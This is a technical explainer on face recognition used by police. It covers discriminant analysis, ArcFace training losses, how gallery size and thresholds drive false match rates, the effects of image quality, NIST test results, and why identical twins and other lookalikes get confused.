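Here μ is the average face. The columns of F are directions in which people differ, and h_i is person i's position along them, so it is the same in every picture of that person. The columns of G are directions in which pictures of one person differ, and w_ij changes from picture to picture. ε_ij is the leftover noise in each pixel. When Prince and Elder moved along the directions in F, the pictures looked like different people, while moving along those in G produced what looked like one person with slightly different pose and lighting.

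The values of h and w are not observed, so training alternates between estimating them from the current F and G and using those estimates to improve F and G. Training does not require inverting S_W, which avoids the main difficulty with Fisherfaces.

To compare two pictures, the system computes a likelihood ratio:

R = P(x₁, x₂ if they share one h) / P(x₁, x₂ if each has its own h)

The system computes both probabilities by averaging over every possible value of h and w, so it doesn't need a single estimate of who the person is.

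Suppose each picture is reduced to one number, which varies among pictures of one person with a variance of 1, and that people's true averages vary around 0 with a variance of 9. If two pictures both give 0, the ratio R is 2.3, so the pair is 2.3 times as likely if the pictures show the same person as if they show different people. If both give 6, R is 12.6. Few people have a value near 6, so sharing it is stronger evidence that the pictures show the same person, although a plain distance measure would treat the two cases as equal. If one picture gives 0 and the other 6, R is about 0.001.

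When an embedding has several independent numbers, the ratios multiply. A direction along which people do not differ contributes a ratio of 1, which has no effect, so nobody has to decide by hand how many directions to keep. An average of only a few pictures is unreliable, so some of the apparent scatter between people is really variation within them. Ioffe's formula corrects for this by subtracting S_W/(n − 1) from S_B, where n is the number of pictures per person and both matrices are averages over all the pictures. With two pictures per person, it subtracts all of S_W.

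The model can also combine several stored pictures of the same person. In the same example, if one custody picture has a value of 6, the model predicts a value of about 5.4 for another picture of that person, with a variance of 1.9. If three pictures average 6, it predicts about 5.8, with a variance of 1.3.

The ratio still has to be weighed against how likely a match was to begin with. If one pair in a thousand shows the same person, R has to exceed 999 for a match to be more likely than not, so an R of 12.6 is very weak evidence.

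Ioffe trained the model on faces from video and tested it on a different collection that included none of the same people. It made fewer mistakes than LDA at every gallery size. Both used the same directions, so the improvement came from how the model combined them. To test how well the model decides whether two pictures show the same thing, Ioffe used photographs of objects instead of faces.

Prince and Elder trained their model on four pictures each of 195 people and tested it on 100 others, where it beat five rival methods, including LDA. In a separate test with 295 people, it named 294 correctly and failed only on one whose head was turned well away from the camera. That test is less like police work, because all 295 people were also in the training set and someone had marked eight points on each face by hand.

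Prince and Elder extended the model in two ways. To handle turned heads, they gave each viewpoint its own F and G but kept each person's h the same across viewpoints. To handle faces that do not fit a single linear model, they used a mixture of several. A mixture of two separated men from women without being given anyone's sex. Both extensions still require someone to decide in advance how to divide up the variation.

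Probabilistic LDA also became computationally demanding to train on the larger collections that might have improved it. In *A Scalable Formulation of Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis*, El Shafey, McCool and colleagues (2013) explain that the standard method must store and invert a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of pictures per person. They found an exact method that avoids this, but by 2014 suppliers were turning to deep networks.

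### Training a network on thousands of people

Liu and Wechsler chose their filters by hand, whereas a deep network learns its filters and every other step between the pixels and the embedding. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and then applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. Many such layers together can undo effects that a single weighted sum cannot, such as the effect of a turned head.

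*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that is open to inspection, unlike the products police buy. It converts a face image cropped to 112 by 112 pixels into an embedding of 512 numbers. That crop size is still standard for popular matchers, according to *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

During training, the network has one extra layer at the end, with a list of 512 weights W_j for each person j in the training set. Multiplying these weights by the embedding x and adding up gives person j a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using a constant b_j for each person:

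p_j = e^(W_j·x + b_j) / Σ_k e^(W_k·x + b_k)

The training loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct person, y. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight in the network to lower this loss. Engineers then discard the last layer, because it covers only the people in the training set and not those in a police gallery, and keep the part that produces embeddings.

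Softmax alone trains the network to score the right person above the others in the training set. Once the network does so comfortably, drawing one person's pictures closer together brings little further gain. That is enough for naming people from a fixed list, but a stranger's embedding may fall between the loosely packed groups.

Centre loss, which Wen and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty for distance from the person's average embedding c_y:

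total loss = softmax loss + (λ/2) Σ ‖x_i − c_y‖²

If each person's average embedding is exact, the sum in the penalty equals the within-class scatter from LDA, added up over all 512 directions. The softmax part of the loss keeps different people apart, while the penalty shrinks the scatter within each person. The averages are hard to keep up to date because the embeddings change throughout training and there are tens of thousands of people.

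### A margin between people

ArcFace gets a similar result without separate averages. It drops the constants b_j and scales every list of weights to length 1 and every embedding to length s. Person j's score then depends only on the angle θ_j between the embedding and W_j, and equals s cos θ_j. Deng and colleagues then add a margin m to the angle for the right person, which makes the task harder during training:

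loss = −log [ e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / (e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s cos θ_j)) ]

They set s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, which is 28.6 degrees.

Suppose a training picture lies 40 degrees from its own person's weights and 60 degrees from those of the only other person. Without the margin, the scores are 64 × 0.766 = 49.0 and 64 × 0.5 = 32.0. The probability of the right person is within a ten-millionth of 1, so the loss is almost zero and training barely moves the picture. With the margin, the 40 degrees counts as 68.6, the right person's score falls to 23.3, and the probability drops to about one in 6,000. The loss is now 8.7, and training pulls the picture towards its own person's weights. The picture has to come within 31.4 degrees of them just for the two scores to be equal. The margin is used only in training, but the gap it creates between people remains when the system is in use.

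SphereFace applies its margin by multiplying the angle, and CosFace by subtracting a constant from the cosine. Deng and colleagues compared both with ArcFace and plain softmax, using the same network and training pictures, on pairs of photographs with a large age gap. ArcFace classified 95.2% of the pairs correctly, CosFace 94.6%, plain softmax 92.3% and SphereFace 91.7%.

They also measured how each loss arranged the embeddings of people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public test collection, after removing anyone who was in the training set. In the next table, the within-person angle is the average angle between a picture's embedding and the average embedding for that person. The between-person angle is the average angle between one person's average embedding and the nearest other person's. The ratio is the between-person angle divided by the within-person angle.

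| Training loss | Within-person angle | Between-person angle | Ratio | Correct on LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on angles, no margin | 34.0° | 65.6° | 1.93 | 98.56% |
| The same, pushing people apart | 35.4° | 67.9° | 1.92 | 98.68% |
| The same, pulling each person together | 12.9° | 26.3° | 2.03 | 98.75% |
| Triplet loss | 27.4° | 55.9° | 2.04 | 98.98% |
| ArcFace | 28.1° | 66.6° | 2.37 | 99.53% |

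Triplet loss trains on three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and requires the matching pair to be closer than a mismatched pair by a margin. Pulling each person's pictures together reduced the within-person angle by more than half, but it also brought different people closer together, so accuracy barely improved. This could have been predicted from Fisher's ratio, which doesn't change when everything shrinks equally. ArcFace has the highest ratio and the best accuracy, although five losses tested on one easy collection are weak evidence for a general rule.

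The training pictures mattered much more than the choice of margin. Deng and colleagues trained the same ArcFace network on different collections and searched for the people from LFW among 1.58 million pictures. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the network identified 26.6% after training on 10,000 people and 81.0% after training on 85,000. Adding pictures of 94,000 Asian celebrities raised the figure to 84.8%.

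### Neural collapse

If training continues after an image classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training pictures, the embeddings of those pictures often settle into a regular arrangement. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. All the pictures of a class end up with nearly the same embedding. The class averages spread out evenly around the overall average, with the same angle between every pair. The cosine of that angle is −1/(c − 1) for c classes, which gives 120 degrees for three classes and just over 90 for a hundred. The last layer's weights line up with the class averages, so the class with the highest score is also the one with the nearest average.

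In that state the last layer is close to a discriminant projection. For two people, LDA's best direction is S_W⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A). If the little scatter that remains within each person is the same in every direction, S_W⁻¹ changes only the length, and the best direction is the line joining the two averages. The difference between the last layer's weights for B and for A points the same way. Fisher's ratio also grows without limit as the scatter within each person shrinks towards zero. LDA finds the best direction in a fixed input, whereas the network reshapes the input until the line joining the averages is the best direction.

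Face networks only partly achieve this arrangement. At most 513 people can be equally spaced in 512 dimensions, and the network that Deng and colleagues measured was trained on 10,000. After training with ArcFace, its training pictures still lay on average 38 degrees from their own person's average, and the nearest other person's average was 66 degrees away. The weights lined up with the averages fairly well, to within 14 degrees, compared with 44 degrees without the margin.

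Neural collapse describes the people in the training set, but police search for people outside it. The LFW figures are reassuring because the nearest new people were 67 degrees apart, about as far as the nearest people in training. In 1997, Belhumeur and colleagues guessed that directions chosen to suit one group of faces would suit others too, and this seems broadly true for networks trained on thousands of people. There are clear exceptions, such as identical twins, whom current networks often confuse.

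### Where the comparison breaks down

LDA has an exact solution, so anyone who applies the same formula to the same pictures gets the same weights. ArcFace's weights also depend on the random values that training starts from. Its larger training run took 180,000 steps with 512 pictures each, or about 16 passes through 5.8 million photographs.

In LDA, the number of people in the training set limits the length of the embedding, whereas ArcFace uses 512 numbers whether it trains on 10,000 people or 85,000. Deng and colleagues showed that their software could train on a million people, at 800 pictures a second on eight graphics cards. Both methods need pictures labelled with the correct names. When Deng and colleagues corrected wrong labels in MegaFace, a test collection with a million distracting pictures, ArcFace's identification rate rose from 81.0% to 98.4%, because many of its apparent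 errors had been errors in the labels.

A second projection on top of the embedding can still help when the people to be found are known in advance. For a contest to find 4,934 people in clips from Chinese television, Deng and colleagues trained a small extra network on the ArcFace embeddings of those people, and their score rose from 79.8% to 86.4%. Researchers have also used discriminant analysis itself for narrow tasks. Zang and colleagues describe a twin recogniser that used a variant of LDA to identify the pair of twins in a picture, then Gabor filters to tell the two apart.

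Companies that sell face recognition to police do not normally publish their loss functions, networks or training pictures, so outsiders can usually only guess whether a given product uses a margin loss. Edakoth and colleagues tested four commercial algorithms, which they identified only as A to D. They report that current systems can miss fewer than 1% of true matches at a false positive rate below 0.0001%, on images like those that governments use. But systems of similar accuracy can make different mistakes. For each algorithm, the researchers picked nine high-scoring pairs of different people from a collection of 2,087. Of the 33 distinct pairs, only three came up for more than one algorithm. One police system may therefore confuse a person with a suspect when another would not.

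## Thresholds, gallery size and image quality

Commercial algorithms can now achieve a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million on good images, but that rate applies to a single comparison. A police search makes one comparison for every picture in the gallery, so the chance of at least one false match is much higher and grows with the size of the gallery.

### From one comparison to a whole search

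Suppose the person in the probe image is not in a gallery of N pictures. Each comparison has a probability equal to the FMR of scoring above the threshold by mistake, and a probability of 1 − FMR of staying below it. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N stay below is (1 − FMR)^N. The search returns a wrong person whenever at least one comparison does not stay below, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

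While N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the result is close to N × FMR, and doubling the gallery doubles the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Beyond that the FPIR levels off towards 100%, but the average number of wrong candidates per search keeps growing. With an FMR of one in a million:

| Pictures in gallery | Average false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.0018 | 0.18% |
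| 18,000 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 19,000,000 | 19 | almost 100% |

The gallery in the last row is about the size of Britain's Police National Database. An algorithm would need an FMR of about one in 19 billion to return a wrong person in only one in a thousand searches of a gallery that size.

The best algorithms can come close to such rates on custody photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) calculated an FMR from the results of a NIST test with 12 million people in the gallery. The 331,201 searches for absent people needed almost 4 trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.25%, about 828 of those searches returned a false match, which gives an FMR of about one in 5 billion. They add that this calculation makes sense only for software that compares the probe with every picture in turn, which some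 products do not do. Some galleries are far bigger. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Clearview AI, an American company whose search tool many US police forces use, claims to have more than 70 billion face images collected from the internet. At an FMR of one in 5 billion, a search of that many pictures would produce about 14 false matches.

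The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and have the same odds of error, but real galleries break that assumption in several ways. Some people are much easier to mistake for someone else. In the National Physical Laboratory's street test of the Corsight software, a lenient threshold of 45 produced 48 false alerts, which came from 27 of the 401 volunteers. If the errors had been independent and equally likely for everyone, they would have involved about 45 volunteers.

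Suppose, as an extreme case, that the average FMR is one in a million, but only because 1% of people have an FMR of one in ten thousand and everyone else has an FMR of zero. Searching a gallery of a million then returns a wrong match for nearly all of that 1% and for nobody else, so the FPIR is 1%, not the 63% that the formula gives.

The make-up of the gallery also affects the FPIR. In the experiments of *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), false matches between people from different demographic groups were about ten times rarer than false matches within a group. If a gallery of 18,000 is 90% men, and the FMR is one in a million within each sex and one in ten million across sexes, a search for an absent man has an FPIR of about 1.6% and a search for an absent woman about 0.3%, although the FMR within each sex is the same. Galleries also hold several pictures of the same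 person. The laboratory's 180,000 custody pictures showed about 116,000 people, and a probe that resembles one picture of somebody is likely to resemble the others.

Testers nevertheless assume that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is proportional to gallery size. The National Physical Laboratory divided its FPIR for 180,000 pictures by ten to get about 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000. This is reasonable if the shorter list is a random sample of the longer one, but a real watchlist is not, and young men may be heavily over-represented on it.

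### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold removes false matches but also loses some true ones. In NIST's 2021 test, Grother and colleagues found that the two best algorithms lost few true matches until the threshold was strict enough to limit false positives to about 1 in 400 searches. Beyond that, misses rose steeply. At 1 in 1,000, those two algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people in a gallery of 12 million, and all the others in the comparison missed more than 8%. At that point, old or poor pictures of the right person were scoring lower than pictures of twins and other lookalikes, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

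With no threshold, a search always returns somebody. Every comparison counts as a possible match, so the FMR is 1 and the formula gives an FPIR of 1 for any gallery size. If four in ten of the people in a force's CCTV stills have no custody record, even a perfect algorithm will put the wrong person first in four in ten searches. According to Grother and colleagues, investigative searches use a threshold of effectively zero because human reviewers are supposed to check the candidates.

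*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) looks for a more reliable sign than a low score that the person searched for is not in the gallery. Its method checks where the top-ranked person's other gallery pictures appear in the results. They should also rank near the top if the match is right, but far down the list if it is wrong, because the resemblance may come from a beard, an expression or the lighting in one picture. In one test with clear probes, when a second picture of the top-ranked person came second, there was about an 85% chance that the person searched for was in the gallery. The method needs several pictures of each person, which a custody gallery often lacks.

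### Rare targets in a large crowd

In a live deployment, how often alerts are right depends on the crowd as well as the software. If P is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, then

share of alerts that are right = P × TPIR / [P × TPIR + (1 − P) × FPIR]

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on a watchlist of 18,000. In the laboratory's street test, a threshold of 55 gave a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of 1 in 5,700. At those rates, the system would give on average about 4.5 true alerts and 1.8 false ones. The next table repeats the calculation with the laboratory's results at other thresholds.

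| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 28% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 72% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 90% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 avoids 11 or 12 false alerts and loses, on average, about a third of one true alert. In a crowd where nearly everyone is innocent, small changes in the FPIR matter far more than small changes in the TPIR.

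Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests keeping the FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. At 1 in 1,000, this crowd would produce an average of about ten false alerts and 4.5 true ones, so about two in three alerts would be false. The proportion would be about the same at 1 in 5,700 if only one wanted person walked past, with an average of 1.8 false alerts and 0.9 true ones. The 1 in 5,700 figure is based on so few errors that the laboratory's margin of error allows for a rate more than twice as high.

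### NIST's latest results

The strongest results come from custody photographs, which NIST calls mugshots and which an attendant takes in good light with the person facing the camera. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm in NIST's 2025 results missed 0.05% of the people it should have found among 1.6 million mugshots, at an FPIR of 0.3%. Errors on that test had fallen to a fifth of their 2020 level.

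NEC (2026), a Japanese supplier, reports an error rate of 0.06% for searches of 12 million people in NIST's February 2026 edition, down from 0.07% for its previous entry. CIOL's *NEC Face Recognition Ranks First in NIST Accuracy Testing* defines this rate as the share of people missed at a fixed false positive rate. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first on mugshots, including the search of 12 million. Its statement gives no error rate, but first place implies a rate no higher than NEC's.

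A gallery more than seven times as large therefore seems to make almost no difference, which appears to conflict with the formula. This is because NIST fixes the FPIR and counts the resulting misses. As a gallery grows, the threshold has to rise to hold the FPIR steady, but with clear photographs the scores for right and wrong matches are far enough apart that the higher threshold causes few extra misses. A police force that keeps the same threshold while its database grows will get more wrong matches. Some products adjust their scores automatically for gallery size.

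Results are worse when nobody controls how the picture is taken. NIST also searches for travellers by comparing photographs from immigration lanes and self-service kiosks with a gallery of visa portraits. IDEMIA Public Security says it came first on the immigration-lane pictures too, with over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry, but again does not give the rate. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in March 2026 one leading system missed about one match in 500 on mugshots and about one in 30 on kiosk pictures. The kiosk result is a large improvement on 2021, when Grother and colleagues found that even the better algorithms often missed more than 20% of kiosk pictures, in which people looked down or the edge of the frame cut off part of the face.

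### Blur, low resolution, angle and age

Stills from CCTV are often worse than anything in those tests. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of lower picture quality alone in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately*. They used mugshots of 12,926 Black men and searched for 2,123 of them, once with their other pictures in the gallery and once without. They then repeated the searches with each probe shrunk to 18 by 18 pixels, which leaves about six pixels between the eyes, and to 14 by 14, which leaves about five.

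They compared three ways of deciding whether a search should return anyone. The first used a single threshold, set on clear pictures. The second reset the threshold for each level of image quality, which a police force could not do because it would need to know the right answers in advance. The third used no threshold, but ran ten separately trained networks and returned a man only if all ten ranked him first. The table gives the share of searches that returned somebody, with two pictures of each man in the gallery.

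| Probe | Man sought | Fixed threshold | Reset threshold | Ten networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | in gallery | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Clear | absent | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | in gallery | 33.0% | 89.5% | 84.2% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | absent | 0% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | in gallery | 0.9% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | absent | 0% | 34.9% | 1.6% |

The fixed threshold gave nearly perfect results on clear pictures but found almost nobody in the worst ones. Resetting it recovered many of the matches, but over a third of the searches for men who weren't in the gallery then returned someone. Even when the man was in the gallery, between 16% and 34% of the matches above the reset threshold were to the wrong man, depending on the gallery. Relying on agreement among ten networks was much safer. When the networks agreed on a man, he was the right one at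 least 97% of the time, although most searches with the worst pictures returned nobody. The ten networks shared one design and one set of training pictures, so networks that differ more might agree less often.

Blurring the pictures moderately had about the same effect as shrinking them to 18 pixels. Storing four pictures of each man instead of one helped somewhat. At 18 pixels, it raised the share of searches in which the ten networks agreed from 78.1% to 88.6%.

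Studies seem to disagree on whether poor images cause false matches or missed ones. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, altered computer-generated faces and searched for them in galleries of 167, using an ArcFace network and its recommended threshold. False positives were most common when the images were close to original quality. Misses rose as quality fell, most of all with blur and low resolution, and the highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. By contrast, *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people match low-resolution faces, warns that heavy blur or very low resolution can raise the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

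The threshold explains most of the difference. Poor image quality lowers the scores of both right and wrong matches, so a search with a fixed threshold returns nobody. Without a threshold, it still returns the highest-scoring person, who may now be the wrong one. On clear pictures, Pangelinan and colleagues' ten networks all put the same man first when he was in the gallery. At 14 pixels, with one stored picture per person, they put between three and four different men first on average. A live camera with a strict threshold will therefore tend to miss people in poor light, while a detective searching with a poor CCTV image will tend to get the wrong names.

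Cuellar and colleagues found that false matches were most likely when the image looked ideal, which is when an investigator has least reason to doubt the result. Low contrast and too much brightness also produced many false matches. Misses rose sharply when the head was turned. In NIST's 2021 test, a few algorithms could match a side view to a gallery of frontal pictures, but only about as well as the best software of 2010 had matched frontal pictures to each other.

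Grother and colleagues stored the earliest picture of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. For every algorithm, the time between pictures added far more misses than enlarging the gallery to 12 million did. The leading algorithms handled ageing well, making fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four.

### The dispute over CCTV

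Suppliers present the NIST tests as a guide to real use. IDEMIA Public Security says its results show "exceptional accuracy at a national scale". Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) disagree in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*. They point out that police cameras capture people in sunglasses, in crowds and in the rain, that some systems search far more faces than NIST's 12 million, and that test subjects may not resemble the people police scan. NIST has added webcam pictures, about 14% of its images, but Canmetin and colleagues consider these still too tidy. The ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group, adds that laboratories do not have the databases that police search. The National Academies say any accuracy figure needs an account of how the photographs were taken.

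Cuellar and colleagues accept that poor images cause more errors, but argue that even then face recognition is more accurate than many older forensic methods. They cite example error rates from earlier studies of 0.0001% false positives and 0.06% misses for face recognition, 0.1% and 7.5% for fingerprint examiners, and 1.01% and 0.37% for firearms examiners.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the face figures come from clear photographs and the false positive rate is for one pair at a time. If the comparisons are independent, a rate of one in a million per pair gives a 63% chance of at least one false match when searching a gallery of a million. The experiment's galleries held only 167 faces. Grother and colleagues also found that the face algorithms they tested could not reach very low FPIRs without missing many people. Software that searches with all ten fingerprints does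 not have this limit.

The National Physical Laboratory's street test comes closest to a neutral test, because it used video from real police deployments. It measured a rate of 89%, well below the mugshot results. The rate ranged from 84% to 93% between days and places, slightly wider than the spread between demographic groups. Conditions still favoured the software. All five days were bright and sunny, the testers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, and the watchlist pictures were taken on the same day as the video.

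Nobody has a test of that kind for CCTV stills. The Federation of American Scientists notes that passport offices hold huge collections of photos of identified people, but no comparable collection exists for pictures taken in difficult conditions. Canmetin and colleagues want independent researchers to have secure access to data from real deployments, which include such pictures.

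## Why similar-looking people are confused

The three volunteers who triggered the false alerts in the National Physical Laboratory's street test each resembled somebody in the gallery. Some pairs of faces differ too little for any set of weights to separate them. Others differ more, but the usual way of choosing weights gives those differences little importance.

### A lookalike in two pixels

In the two-pixel example, person A's pictures have the values (0, 1), (4, 0) and (8, 2), with the mouth pixel first. Suppose a third person, C, looks very much like A. Each of C's pictures matches one of A's, but with 1 added to the mouth value and 0.5 to the brow value, which gives (1, 1.5), (5, 0.5) and (9, 2.5).

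C's pictures vary among themselves exactly as A's do, so S_W is the same for A and C as it was for A and B. Only d, the difference between the two averages, has changed. It is (1, 4) for A and B, and (1, 0.5) for A and C. Along the best direction for two people, S_W⁻¹d, the separation is

dᵀS_W⁻¹d

The separation between two people is the squared gap between their averages divided by the scatter within each person. For A and B, the separation is 5.02. For A and C, S_W⁻¹d is (0, 24) divided by 192, or (0, 0.125). Their separation is therefore 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, about 80 times smaller.

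The best direction for A and C therefore uses the brow alone. A's pictures fall at 0, 1 and 2 along it and C's at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so every picture's nearest neighbour belongs to the other person. Other weights would not help, because LDA has already found the best ones.

Six pictures are too few to measure an error rate, but a simple model gives an estimate. Suppose each person's pictures follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread for everyone, and an unknown picture is equally likely to show either person. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is then

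error = Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ = √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Δ is the gap between the two people in standard deviations. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of one person's pictures. It can be estimated as S_W/4, because computing two averages from six pictures leaves four independent deviations.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
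| Separation, dᵀS_W⁻¹d | 5.02 | 0.0625 |
| Gap in standard deviations, Δ | 4.48 | 0.5 |
| Lowest possible error | 1.3% | 40% |
| Other person's pictures accepted by a rule that accepts 95% of A's | 0.6% | 92% |

Guessing would give an error of 50%, and the best method does only slightly better on A and C. The last row describes a system that accepts any picture close enough to A's average. If it is lenient enough to recognise A 95% of the time, it also accepts C 92% of the time.

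More information can separate A and C. Averaging four independent pictures of the unknown person would double Δ to 1 and cut the error to 31%, although consecutive frames of one CCTV clip are far from independent. Extra measurements also help, because the Δ² values of independent measurements add together. If C differed from A by half a standard deviation on each of 80 independent measurements, the error would fall to B's 1.3%. An embedding of several hundred numbers can therefore separate people who differ slightly in many ways, but it will still fail on people who differ in only a few ways or in ways it does not record.

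### How Fisher's criterion neglects close pairs

With more than two people, LDA has to choose directions that suit everyone at once. The between-class scatter can also be written as a sum over pairs of people:

S_B = (1/N) Σ over pairs i, j, of N_i N_j (μ_i − μ_j)(μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ

Each pair counts in proportion to the square of the distance between its averages. On the brow pixel, the squared distances are 16 for A and B, 12.25 for B and C, and 0.25 for A and C, so the only pair that is hard to tell apart contributes less than 1% of the total.

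This can lead LDA to choose the wrong direction. Suppose software measures the jaw width and eye spacing of three other people, D, E and F. Across pictures of one person, the two measurements vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The embedding can hold only one number.

| Measurement | D | E | F | Sum of squared gaps | Average error over the three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
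| Jaw width | 0 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 17% |
| Eye spacing | 0 | 6 | 3 | 54 | 4.5% |

LDA picks jaw width, which separates F from the others almost perfectly but does not help tell D from E. Eye spacing separates all three people fairly well, but it scores much lower because moving F from five standard deviations away to ten raises the score a great deal while preventing hardly any mistakes. If LDA could keep two numbers, it would keep both. Neglecting close pairs causes mistakes when there are more people to separate than numbers to separate them with.

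Loog, Duin and Haeb-Umbach (2001), in *Multiclass linear dimension reduction by weighted pairwise Fisher criteria*, pointed out this built-in weighting and replaced it with a function that can give close pairs more influence and adds little computing time. In the example, D and E are 6 apart, and F is 10.4 from each of them. Dividing the squared gaps by the fourth power of these distances gives eye spacing a score of 0.029 and jaw width 0.017, so the better measurement scores higher. With division by only the square, jaw width still scores higher, 1.8 to 1.2. The result depends on how strongly the designer favours close pairs.

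Later methods avoid a single sum over everybody. *Adaptive weighted multiclass linear discriminant analysis* measures the scatter for each pair of people separately. *Pareto models for discriminative multiclass linear dimensionality reduction* treats the distance between each pair as a separate objective and searches for solutions that balance these objectives.

Reweighting can only bring out a difference that the measurements contain. It would separate D from E, but not A from C, for whom even the best direction leaves an error of 40%.

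The softmax formula in ArcFace already separates close pairs more strongly than distant ones. Training pushes a picture's embedding away from each wrong person in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to that person. With ArcFace's scale of 64, the push away from someone 60 degrees from the embedding is about 25,000 times as strong as the push away from someone 70 degrees away. But this works only on people in the training set, and few of them have a twin there.

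### Identical twins in the NIST test

According to Zang and colleagues, identical twins occur in three to four of every 1,000 births. In the NIST report *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested 478 algorithms on 5,938 photographs of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 10,000 comparisons between unrelated people of the same sex gave a false match. At that threshold, most algorithms falsely matched identical twins 98% or 99% of the time.

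The table shows results for four companies that have been linked to police searches, and for Aigen, whose algorithm did best on identical twins among the generally accurate ones. The companies submitted prototypes, which may differ from the products police use.

| Entry | Identical twins accepted | Same-sex fraternal twins accepted | Different-sex fraternal twins accepted | True matches missed on mugshots |
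|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEMIA | 99.6% | 78.3% | 5.9% | 0.22% |
| Clearview AI | 99.4% | 79.7% | 1.5% | 0.21% |
| Corsight | 99.3% | 80.4% | 0% | 0.24% |
| Cognitec | 99.4% | 77.5% | 5.9% | 0.48% |
| Aigen | 47.5% | 35.9% | 8.8% | 1.37% |

Aigen's entry missed about six times as many true matches as the leading entries. Much of its advantage with twins also disappeared on a second set of pictures, from travel and immigration checks, where it wrongly matched 72% of twins, against 79% for Cognitec and 85% for Clearview AI. That set mixed identical and same-sex fraternal twins, and the records did not show which were which.

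Fraternal twins share about half their genes, like other siblings. Their results therefore suggest that a suspect's brother or sister could also cause false matches. However, NIST left ordinary siblings out of the test, and a difference in age would probably help tell them apart.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because pictures of two identical twins scored about as high as two mugshots of one person. General improvements in accuracy have not helped either. Between 2019 and 2021, the developer 3Divi cut the share of true matches its entries missed from 0.68% to 0.26%, but the share of same-sex fraternal twins they accepted as the same person rose from 73% to 80%.

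The 99% figure may be a little high for police work. The best pictures came from the Twins Days festival in Ohio, where Zang and colleagues note that twins often coordinate their hair, make-up and clothes. NIST also compared pictures taken on the same day, whereas a custody photograph and a later image would differ more. Scores between twins also fell with age, though usually not below the threshold. About 85% of the festival participants were white and most pictures showed people aged 20 to 39, so the test provides little evidence of how results vary between groups.

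### The Celeb Twins test

In 2026, Zang and colleagues collected 12 web photographs of each person in 80 sets of celebrity twins. For each set, they made 132 pairs of photographs of the same person and 132 pairs with one photograph of each twin, for 21,120 pairs in all. They tested 12 networks on these pairs, one for each combination of four training losses, including ArcFace, and three public training collections.

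The networks classified between 73% and 76.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with an average of at least 97% on five standard test collections. Guessing would give 50%, so the embeddings contain some information that distinguishes identical twins.

Results varied widely between sets of twins. ArcFace, the most accurate network at 76.5%, scored 90% or more on 17 sets and below 60% on seven. Pictures that gave good results tended to show people facing the camera with nothing covering their faces. The researchers pointed to caps, hair over the forehead and turned heads in the difficult sets. These change a picture by more than the small difference between twins, just as the mouth pixel varied far more than the gap between A and C.

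The score of 76% correct can't be compared directly with NIST's 99% false match rate, because the two tests measure different things. NIST measured how often pairs of twins passed a threshold set for unrelated people. Zang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the other twins in their collection, and counted mistakes on both same-person pairs and twin pairs. They note that the same algorithm could have a 99% false match rate in the NIST test and still be 75% accurate in theirs. The two-pixel example shows the same difference. A rule that reliably recognises A accepts 92% of C's pictures, while a boundary placed between the two people gives an error of 40%.

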